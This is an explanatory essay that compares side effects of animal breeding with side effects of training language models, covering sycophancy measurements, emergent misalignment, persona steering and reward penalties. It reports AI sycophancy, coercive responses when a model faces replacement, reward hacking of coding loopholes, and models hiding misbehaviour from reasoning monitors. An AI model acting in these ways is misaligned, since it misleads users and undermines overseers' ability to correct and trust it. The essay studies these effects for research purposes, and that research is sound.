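For example, suppose that an accurate answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the main signal has 70 per cent of the weight and user approval the rest, the accurate answer scores higher overall, by 0.71 to 0.66. At 50 per cent, the flattering one scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. The ranking reverses when the main signal's weight falls below 60 per cent. Starting from 70 per cent, one change that cut the weight by 7 points would leave the accurate answer ahead, but two such changes would put the flattering one ahead.

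OpenAI didn't intend to reward flattery, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement itself. That makes the sycophancy more like the result of a breeder's unnoticed preference than an example of hitchhiking. The company's account is also an early assessment of its own product and doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### How sycophantic are current models?

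Researchers use the word for several behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three measures:

- how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects,
- how often it shares the user's stated opinion on subjects such as politics or philosophy,
- how often it goes too far to protect the user's self-image.

A model could do well on one of these and badly on another, just as a mouse can tolerate a hand without approaching it.

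One of the newest comparisons, *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), covers 17 models and finds large differences between families:

| Model family | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 40% |
| Qwen | 35% |
| Gemma | 30% |
| GPT | 12% |
| Gemini | 11% |

All eight closed models, whose makers don't release the parameters, had rates of 17.5 per cent or less, but only two of the open models did. The subject of the conversation mattered about as much as the model family, with rates of 39 per cent for education and 7 per cent for the environment.

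Among the 12 models for which the study had a measure of general capability, the more capable ones were much less sycophantic. Earlier evidence suggested the opposite. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that when Perez and colleagues first measured sycophancy on a large scale, larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often. The two studies measure different things, and size isn't the same as capability, but models don't seem bound to become more sycophantic as they improve.

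Closed models have the lowest rates of sycophancy, though they probably get at least as much training in helpfulness as open ones. This suggests that training for compliance doesn't always produce sycophancy. But the makers of closed models may also train directly against sycophancy, especially since the GPT-4o update. Comparing finished products can't separate these effects, because the models differ in size, data and training.

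The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" made models reverse their answers on 46 per cent of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially if the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. Another model usually scores the answers, and often nobody has checked its judgements against people's. A rate of 12 per cent on one test and 46 per cent on another therefore doesn't mean that the second group of models is four times as sycophantic.

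### Narrow training that spread

Some links between traits are much more surprising. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on computer code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This is called emergent misalignment. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, models trained on insecure code or bad advice can recommend illegal acts and express disturbing views. Lulla, Collins and colleagues write in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) that training on simple wrong answers can have a similar effect.

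Lulla and colleagues looked for such links among the dark triad of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude to others), traits that psychologists had already found together in people. They first gave 318 people questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games involving risk or deception. A tendency to take pleasure in other people's suffering best connected the three traits.

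They then trained language models on answers to personality questionnaires, sometimes as few as 36 items. The models also changed on measures that weren't in the training items, in ways that resembled the antisocial people in the first study. Memorised answers could hardly explain this, so the researchers conclude that the training brought out personality patterns the models had already learned.

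That conclusion is plausible, and it suggests why so few examples were enough. Novels, news reports and psychology textbooks describe people who enjoy revenge, and those people also tend to lie and manipulate. A model trained to answer a questionnaire like such a person can infer the other traits from the text it was trained on earlier. Its resemblance to humans would then partly reflect how humans write about one another, and might include traits that people wrongly associate with dark personalities.

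All these experiments trained undesirable behaviour. A model that learns to write insecure code without warning the user, for example, is if anything learning to serve the user badly. The experiments show that training a language model to have one trait can give it others, sometimes surprisingly different ones, but they don't show that training for compliance does this.

Developers reward models for serving users, but also for refusing requests that might be disguised attacks. Hryszko argues that this contradiction makes models sycophantic in ordinary use and coercive under threat, such as in a test scenario where a company is about to replace the model. Hryszko tested four models in 3,000 trials, changing only how the instructions described the relationship between the model and people. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro produced enough coercive responses to compare, and its rate fell from 41.5 to 19.0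 per cent.

The experiment shows that the wording of instructions affects how models behave. It didn't change any model's training, so it can't show that rewarding compliance and suspicion together caused the coercion. To test that, researchers would have to train copies of one model, rewarding compliance in some, suspicion in others, and both in the rest.

### Comparing breeding with training

Side effects in animals and in language models have similar possible causes, but each comparison holds only up to a point.

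| Breeding foxes | Training a language model | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| One gene affects several traits (pleiotropy) | One internal feature affects several behaviours | Training can alter what the feature does |
| Neighbouring genes are inherited together (linkage) | Two behaviours occur together in the training text | Developers can change the text |
| Chance changes a small herd (drift) | Random seeds change the result of training | Repeating a run is usually much easier |
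| A few founders shape the whole herd | Every run starts from the same trained network | Developers can often start from another network |
| Breeders choose among existing animals | Updates adjust a single network | Training can teach behaviour the network never showed |

Shared features may explain emergent misalignment. According to Lulla and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that narrow training can activate features associated with a bad persona. If such a feature influences both dishonest and hostile answers, training that strengthens it to produce one kind will also affect the other.

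However, the link can be looser than this suggests. Hryszko reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks with loopholes, and that the models went from exploiting the loopholes to much broader misbehaviour. Changing one line of the prompt, so that it presented the exploitation differently, reduced the spread by 75 to 90 per cent. Whatever connects the behaviours in the model therefore depends partly on context, whereas a gene that affects both coat and hearing would do so however the coat was described.

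If Ibrahim and colleagues are right that warm people tend to avoid contradicting others, co-occurrence in text is the better explanation for why models trained to be warm also become sycophantic. Training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as good therapists, might then separate the two traits, as recombination separates neighbouring genes. If a model trained this way still became more sycophantic as it became warmer, a shared feature would be more likely. The researchers suggest training on such examples but say nobody knows yet whether it would work.

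Repeating training with different random seeds is a good way to test whether a result is due to chance, and no fox breeder has been able to repeat an experiment 18 times, as the hint experiment did. But all 18 runs started from the same small model, so they can rule out a fluke of one training run but not a peculiarity of that model. Similarly, several tame lines bred from the same Canadian foxes could all have white patches because the founders carried Star. The warmth experiment handles this problem better because it used five different models.

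The deepest difference is that training changes a network directly. Fox breeders couldn't alter a gene. They could only decide which foxes had pups. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update instead moves all the trainable parameters a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the average reward $R$ fastest. The effect on another trait $T$ is approximately

$$\Delta T \approx \eta \, \nabla T \cdot \nabla R$$

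$\nabla R$ is the list of how much the reward would change if each parameter changed slightly, and $\nabla T$ is the same list for the trait. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a number that corresponds to the genetic covariance in breeding. If that number is zero, a small update does not change the trait.

The hint experiment trained about 4.4 million parameters. Two random changes to that many parameters would typically have a correlation of only about 0.0005. Real updates are far from random, but the figure suggests that large side effects rarely come from pure coincidence. More often, the trained behaviour and the side effect probably rely on the same parts of the network. In a small herd of foxes, by contrast, chance alone can easily make two unrelated traits common together.

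Direct adjustment also removes a limit on selection. A breeder can't select for a variant that no fox carries. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit at first, since it can only reward answers the model produces, but supervised fine-tuning can use examples the model might never have written itself. Both methods change parameters that the model also uses for other prompts, so its behaviour can change in situations that never came up in training. This is how training on insecure code could affect conversations about other subjects.

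### Passing the test without the intended disposition

Breeders and developers both select by test scores. The fox breeders wanted tame foxes, but they could only choose foxes that behaved tamely when somebody offered a hand. OpenAI wanted a helpful model. Before it launched the April update, the new model did well on routine behaviour tests, and users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers felt the model seemed slightly off, but no test before the launch measured sycophancy.

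Strong penalties on an imperfect test can favour AI systems that only appear to comply or that evade the evaluation. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model of systems that compete to be deployed. Suppose evaluators wrongly penalise 5 per cent of honest systems but penalise only 1 per cent of systems that concentrate on looking good, and that looking good takes 2 units of effort. With a penalty of 20 units, an honest system loses 1 unit on average, and one that concentrates on looking good loses 2.2, including the effort. With a penalty of 100, the honest system loses 5 and the other loses 3, so honesty becomes the worse strategy.

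Lo and Zhao's work is theoretical, but they cite a real case in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Strong training pressure led the models to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

Fox breeders could check the hand test independently by measuring the stress hormones in a calm fox's blood. The reward in post-training usually has no such check. Two dispositions that lead to the same answers in training earn the same reward, even if only one was intended. In the hint experiment, a model that could do the sums and a model that copied the hints would have scored the same whenever the hint was right. When 90 per cent of the hints were right, their scores could differ on only one question in ten.

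## How can unwanted side effects be found and limited?

Breeders need an unselected control line to know what selection has done to their animals. The control animals live in the same sheds and eat the same feed as the selected ones, so a change that appears in both lines probably came from the weather, disease or better care. *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production* describes an Egyptian experiment with 2,880 hens over four generations. The breeders selected one line for more eggs and another for heavier eggs, and left a third line unselected.

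A control line can't rule out chance, because it drifts too. If each line has an effective population size of $N_e$, then after $t$ generations chance alone gives the average of an unselected trait a standard deviation of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{t\,h^2}{N_e}}$$

With a heritability of 0.25, ten generations and an effective population size of 50, genetic drift alone gives a line's average a standard deviation of 0.22, measured in standard deviations of the trait. Both of the lines being compared drift, so the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the lines differ in an unselected trait by more than roughly 0.6 trait standard deviations, chance is an unlikely explanation.

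Splitting each line in two hardly reduces this uncertainty if the total number of animals stays the same, because smaller lines drift more. But it lets the breeder see how much two lines differ after the same treatment, which was impossible with the single line of tame foxes.

Crossing lines helps a breeder decide what to do about a side effect. If the side effect separates from tameness in the descendants, as white spots did in the rats, the breeder can keep the tame animals that lack it. If the two traits stay together, the breeder has to compromise.

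Breeders can notice side effects only in traits they measure, so egg companies measure many. According to WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments*, hens that react strongly to strangers can still have perfect feathers, so one behavioural score is a poor guide to another. The companies also send daughters of the same cock to different farms and housing types, because some families do well in one place and badly in another.

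### Selecting on several traits

A textbook from Iowa State University describes three ways to select on more than one trait. In tandem selection, the breeder improves one trait and then moves on to the next, which may undo some of the earlier progress if the traits conflict. With independent culling levels, the breeder sets a minimum for each trait and discards every animal that misses one, however good it is otherwise. A selection index avoids this by adding the traits into one score, so that strength in one can make up for weakness in another:

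$$I = b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ are an animal's measurements, expressed as differences from the average, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their weights. The best weights depend on how much the breeder values each trait, how heritable the traits are and how closely they are correlated. *Restricted Selection Indices* (Kempthorne and Nordskog, 1959) credits the method to Smith, who devised it for plants in 1936, and Hazel, who extended it to breeding values in 1943.

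van der Werf (2005), in *Genetic change of multiple traits*, works through an example with cattle. The breeder wants heavier calves, but heavier calves also eat more. Weight has a heritability of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 17 kg. Daily feed intake has a heritability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 2 kg. The genetic correlation between them is 0.5, and the correlation between the measurements is 0.2. The breeder keeps the best 38 per cent of animals, which gives a selection intensity of 1.

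A restricted index holds one trait still. Here, that means choosing the weights so that the index has no genetic covariance with feed intake. The genetic covariance of weight and intake is 5.38, and the genetic variance of intake is 1, so the condition is

$$5.38\,b_1 + 1 \times b_2 = 0$$

If $b_1$ is 1, $b_2$ has to be −5.38. A calf that is 10 kg heavier than average but eats 1 kg more a day then scores 4.62, which is less than the 5 scored by a calf that is 5 kg heavier and eats an average amount. The restricted index's row in the table is calculated from these figures, and the other rows are van der Werf's.

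| What the breeder selects on | Gain in weight per generation | Change in daily feed intake |
|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 6.80 kg | +0.32 kg |
| Both measurements, with no penalty on intake | 6.93 kg | +0.40 kg |
| Both, with a penalty of 4 per kg of intake | 6.68 kg | +0.28 kg |
| Both, with a penalty of 8 per kg of intake | 5.42 kg | +0.08 kg |
| Restricted index | 4.76 kg | 0 |

Selecting for weight while holding intake constant gives about 30 per cent less progress than selecting on weight alone. Reducing the side effect sacrifices much less progress than removing it. Compared with no penalty, the penalty of 4 cuts the rise in intake by 30 per cent but the gain in weight by only 4 per cent.

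Some of the possible gain in weight is lost because the breeder doesn't know each animal's breeding values exactly. With exact values, a genetic correlation of 0.5 between weight and intake would reduce the gain by only 13 per cent. But intake isn't very heritable, so the index wrongly rejects some heavy calves that eat a lot for reasons they won't pass on. If the genetic correlation were 1, no index could increase weight while holding intake constant.

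Restricted indices also tend to stop working. The restriction relies on a balance between genes that raise the restricted trait and genes that lower it, and selection changes how common those genes are. *Changes in genetic parameters under restricted index selection* explains that breeders would need to know which genes make up the covariance to predict side effects accurately over many generations. Otherwise they have to keep re-estimating the correlations.

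### Muir's hens

Caged hens peck one another, sometimes to death. Farmers usually limit the damage by trimming the birds' beaks, which is painful. The geneticist William Muir tried to breed hens that would not need trimming. He housed each cock's daughters together in cages of nine, with their beaks intact, and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*).

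| Result in a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Much of the gain in eggs came from hens living longer, but the daily laying rate also rose, from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hens. Muir also kept an unselected control line, but in single-bird cages, where 9.1 per cent died in generation 6. The control line therefore doesn't show how many unselected hens would have died in group cages by then, so better care might explain some of the improvement.

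A later comparison dealt with this problem by putting three stocks in both single-bird and 12-hen cages. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, report the results:

| Stock | Deaths by 58 weeks of age in 12-hen cages | Rank for eggs in single-bird cages |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial hens, selected for individual output in single-bird cages | 89% | 1st |
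| Unselected control | 54% | 3rd |
| Group-selected hens | 20% | 2nd |

A breeder who tested only in single-bird cages would have chosen the commercial hens, but the group-selected hens laid the most in 12-hen cages. Commercial farms dim the lights and trim beaks, so fewer hens would die there than in this test. The test also included only one line of each kind, but genetic drift is an unlikely explanation for differences this large in the predicted direction.

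### Why the unit of selection matters

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, split a hen's breeding value in a cage of $n$ birds into two parts:

$$A_{\text{total}} = A_{\text{direct}} + (n-1)\,A_{\text{social}}$$

$A_{\text{direct}}$ is the effect of a hen's genes on her own output, and $A_{\text{social}}$ is their effect on the output of each cage mate. Suppose a bully's genes make her lay ten more eggs but make each of her eight cage mates lay three fewer. Her total effect is 10 − (8 × 3) = −14 eggs. A breeder who looks only at each hen's own eggs will breed from the bully and get more bullies, but will reject her if he counts the whole cage's eggs.

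Selecting hens by cage works much better when relatives are housed together. Sisters share many genes, so a family of bullies mostly harms itself, and its cage does noticeably worse than the others. If the bullies are scattered among unrelated hens, most cages do about equally badly.

Ellen and colleagues calculated the effects of selecting hens for survival. In their crossbred hens, birds that live longer tend to shorten the lives of others. Selecting individuals from cages of unrelated crossbred hens would shorten average survival by 8.1 days per generation, while selecting whole groups of full sisters would lengthen it by 24.1 days. In purebred hens, which didn't have this conflict, even individual selection among unrelated hens would add 9.7 days. So individual selection doesn't always make animals more harmful to each other, and breeders have to measure the social effects to know whether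 it will.

Changing which animals live together can be enough to limit side effects. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* compared quail housed in families with quail housed in random groups. The breeders selected both sets for body weight, using the same statistical method. According to Ellen and colleagues, the quail in family cages gained weight ten times as fast over the experiment, and 6.6 per cent of them died, compared with 8.5 per cent of the others.

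Results on commercial farms have been less impressive. In a trial by Ellen's team, a company chose breeding hens by how long their caged sisters survived. The selected line outlived its control by 13 days in the first generation and 19 in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth. Selection was weak because the company had to choose parents before most of the survival data came in. Hens in different generations also lived on different farms.

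The trial also had side effects. The selected hens were less fearful, had more serotonin in their blood and reacted less strongly when people restrained them, although, unlike the foxes, they were not selected for tameness. Muir's group-selected hens also survived heat better than the other two stocks. But group selection increases inbreeding, because breeders keep or reject whole families.

### Tracking traits while a model trains

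Developers of AI models can keep a better control for comparison than any breeder, because a saved copy of the network doesn't drift. They can also save copies during training and test each one for traits that the reward doesn't measure. Soubki and colleagues recommend doing this throughout reinforcement learning, not just at the end. In their experiment on internal features, most of the change came in the first few updates, when a developer could still have stopped the run before using much compute.

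Traits inside the network are harder to track, because the same text can activate a feature differently after training. Soubki and colleagues froze the layers they measured, but they say this may be impractical in real training.

Repeating a training run with different random seeds serves the same purpose as using replicate lines in a breeding experiment. If a developer trains three copies of a model with a change and three without, and the change has no effect, the three altered copies will still have the three highest scores for an unwanted trait one time in 20. With three runs of each kind, the developer can therefore detect a large side effect but is likely to miss a small one.

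Developers could also put a selection index into the reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda s$$

Here $s$ is the trait's score in an answer and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. If a flattering answer scores 1.0 on the task and 0.5 for flattery, and a plain answer scores 0.9 and 0, the plain answer scores higher overall once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2. The researchers haven't tested this penalty, so their work doesn't show how much it would reduce progress on the task. The cattle example suggests starting with a small penalty. A large one also increases the incentive for the model to hide the trait from whatever scores it, as happened with misbehaviour in models' written reasoning.

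Muir's result suggests also examining what the reward measures. A thumbs-up rates one answer when somebody reads it, much as a breeder might count one hen's eggs. If flattery leads the user to a bad decision a week later, the rating doesn't reflect that harm. Rewarding the outcome of a whole conversation or project would account for more of the harm, but would be slower and harder to measure.

### Finding and countering a trait inside the network

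In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent traits such as sycophancy as directions in a network's internal activity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language. It produces one set of answers that show the trait and one that don't, and takes the difference between the network's average activity in the two:

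$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{without trait}}$$

A developer can monitor how far a model's activity moves along $\mathbf{v}$ during training, or subtract $\mathbf{v}$ while the model writes. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds $\mathbf{v}$ during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The added vector already supplies the trait, so training puts less pressure on the network to learn it.

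Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for side effects of this cure. They fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), with different amounts of steering. General knowledge scores hardly changed, by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of tests. But steering against hallucination greatly changed how often the models carried out harmful requests:

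| Model | Hallucination score with the strongest steering | Harmful requests carried out, without steering | With the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The steering affected refusals more than hallucination, which was its target. That side effect was welcome, but steering against sycophancy had mixed effects on safety. In the largest model, safety did not change on one test and improved slightly on another, but on a third the share of unsafe requests the model complied with rose from 42 to 59 per cent. A developer who ran only one of these tests would have misjudged the overall effect on safety.

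The unsteered copies were an essential control because the training data affected safety. Without steering, Llama carried out 61 per cent of harmful requests after training on hallucination examples but 8 per cent after training on sycophancy examples. Much of the apparent benefit of steering may have come from undoing damage done by the training data. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

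Steering can also increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, which made about 24 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When they steered it away from the misaligned direction during training, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. This happened with all three seeds, but not when they steered in random directions. The logic of preventative steering suggests that if steering holds the model back from a trait that would help it fit the examples, training may push harder towards the trait to compensate.

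Other methods reduce misalignment without removing it:

- **Blocking features.** *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discouraged training from strengthening a few internal features and cut emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent. It came back when training went on for long enough, possibly through other features or layers, much as a restricted index can fail after several generations.
- **Steering towards honesty.** *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tried this on a model that had become misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Its honesty rose above the original model's, but its rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7 per cent to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent.
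- **Harmless training beforehand.** *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four kinds. All four lowered average misalignment, but only one, which trained the model in self-recognition, lowered it on all four measures.

### Teaching a rule or a character

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, gives a reason to expect side effects even from sensible rules. The company's current understanding is that training a model in quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. The constitution's example is a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations. A model that learns to do this even when it isn't in the person's interest might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person's needs, which could affect its behaviour elsewhere.

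For this reason, Anthropic prefers to explain its reasoning and cultivate judgement, with few firm rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. This difference also affects the search for side effects, because a developer can easily count how often a model breaks a rule, but good judgement is much harder to score.

The example is hypothetical, but experiments support the idea that what a behaviour implies about the model affects how far it spreads. Drake and Eberstadt tried inoculation, in which the training prompts present the unwanted behaviour as something the user asked for. A model that writes insecure code on request doesn't have to be malicious. After training on insecure code, 4.75 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned without inoculation, and none were with it. Context had a similar effect with the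 coding loopholes, but the inoculation experiment used flawed code rather than well-meant rules.

### Traits that nobody thought to measure

All these methods depend on choosing the right traits to measure. Earlier tests of preventative steering measured only capability, so they couldn't have revealed its effect on refusals. Breeders have the same problem, even when they track many traits. *Genetic architecture of backfat thickness in laying hens* describes a commercial line that breeders select for egg number, egg quality, body weight, survival and behaviour, but not directly for fatness.

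Testers who explore without a checklist can help find side effects. The few who thought OpenAI's April 2025 update seemed slightly off might have helped in this way. Keeping controls also helps, but only once someone suspects a particular trait. A developer who has saved copies of a model from before and during training can then test them for that trait, even if nobody had it in mind at the time, and a breeder with an unselected line can do much the same.
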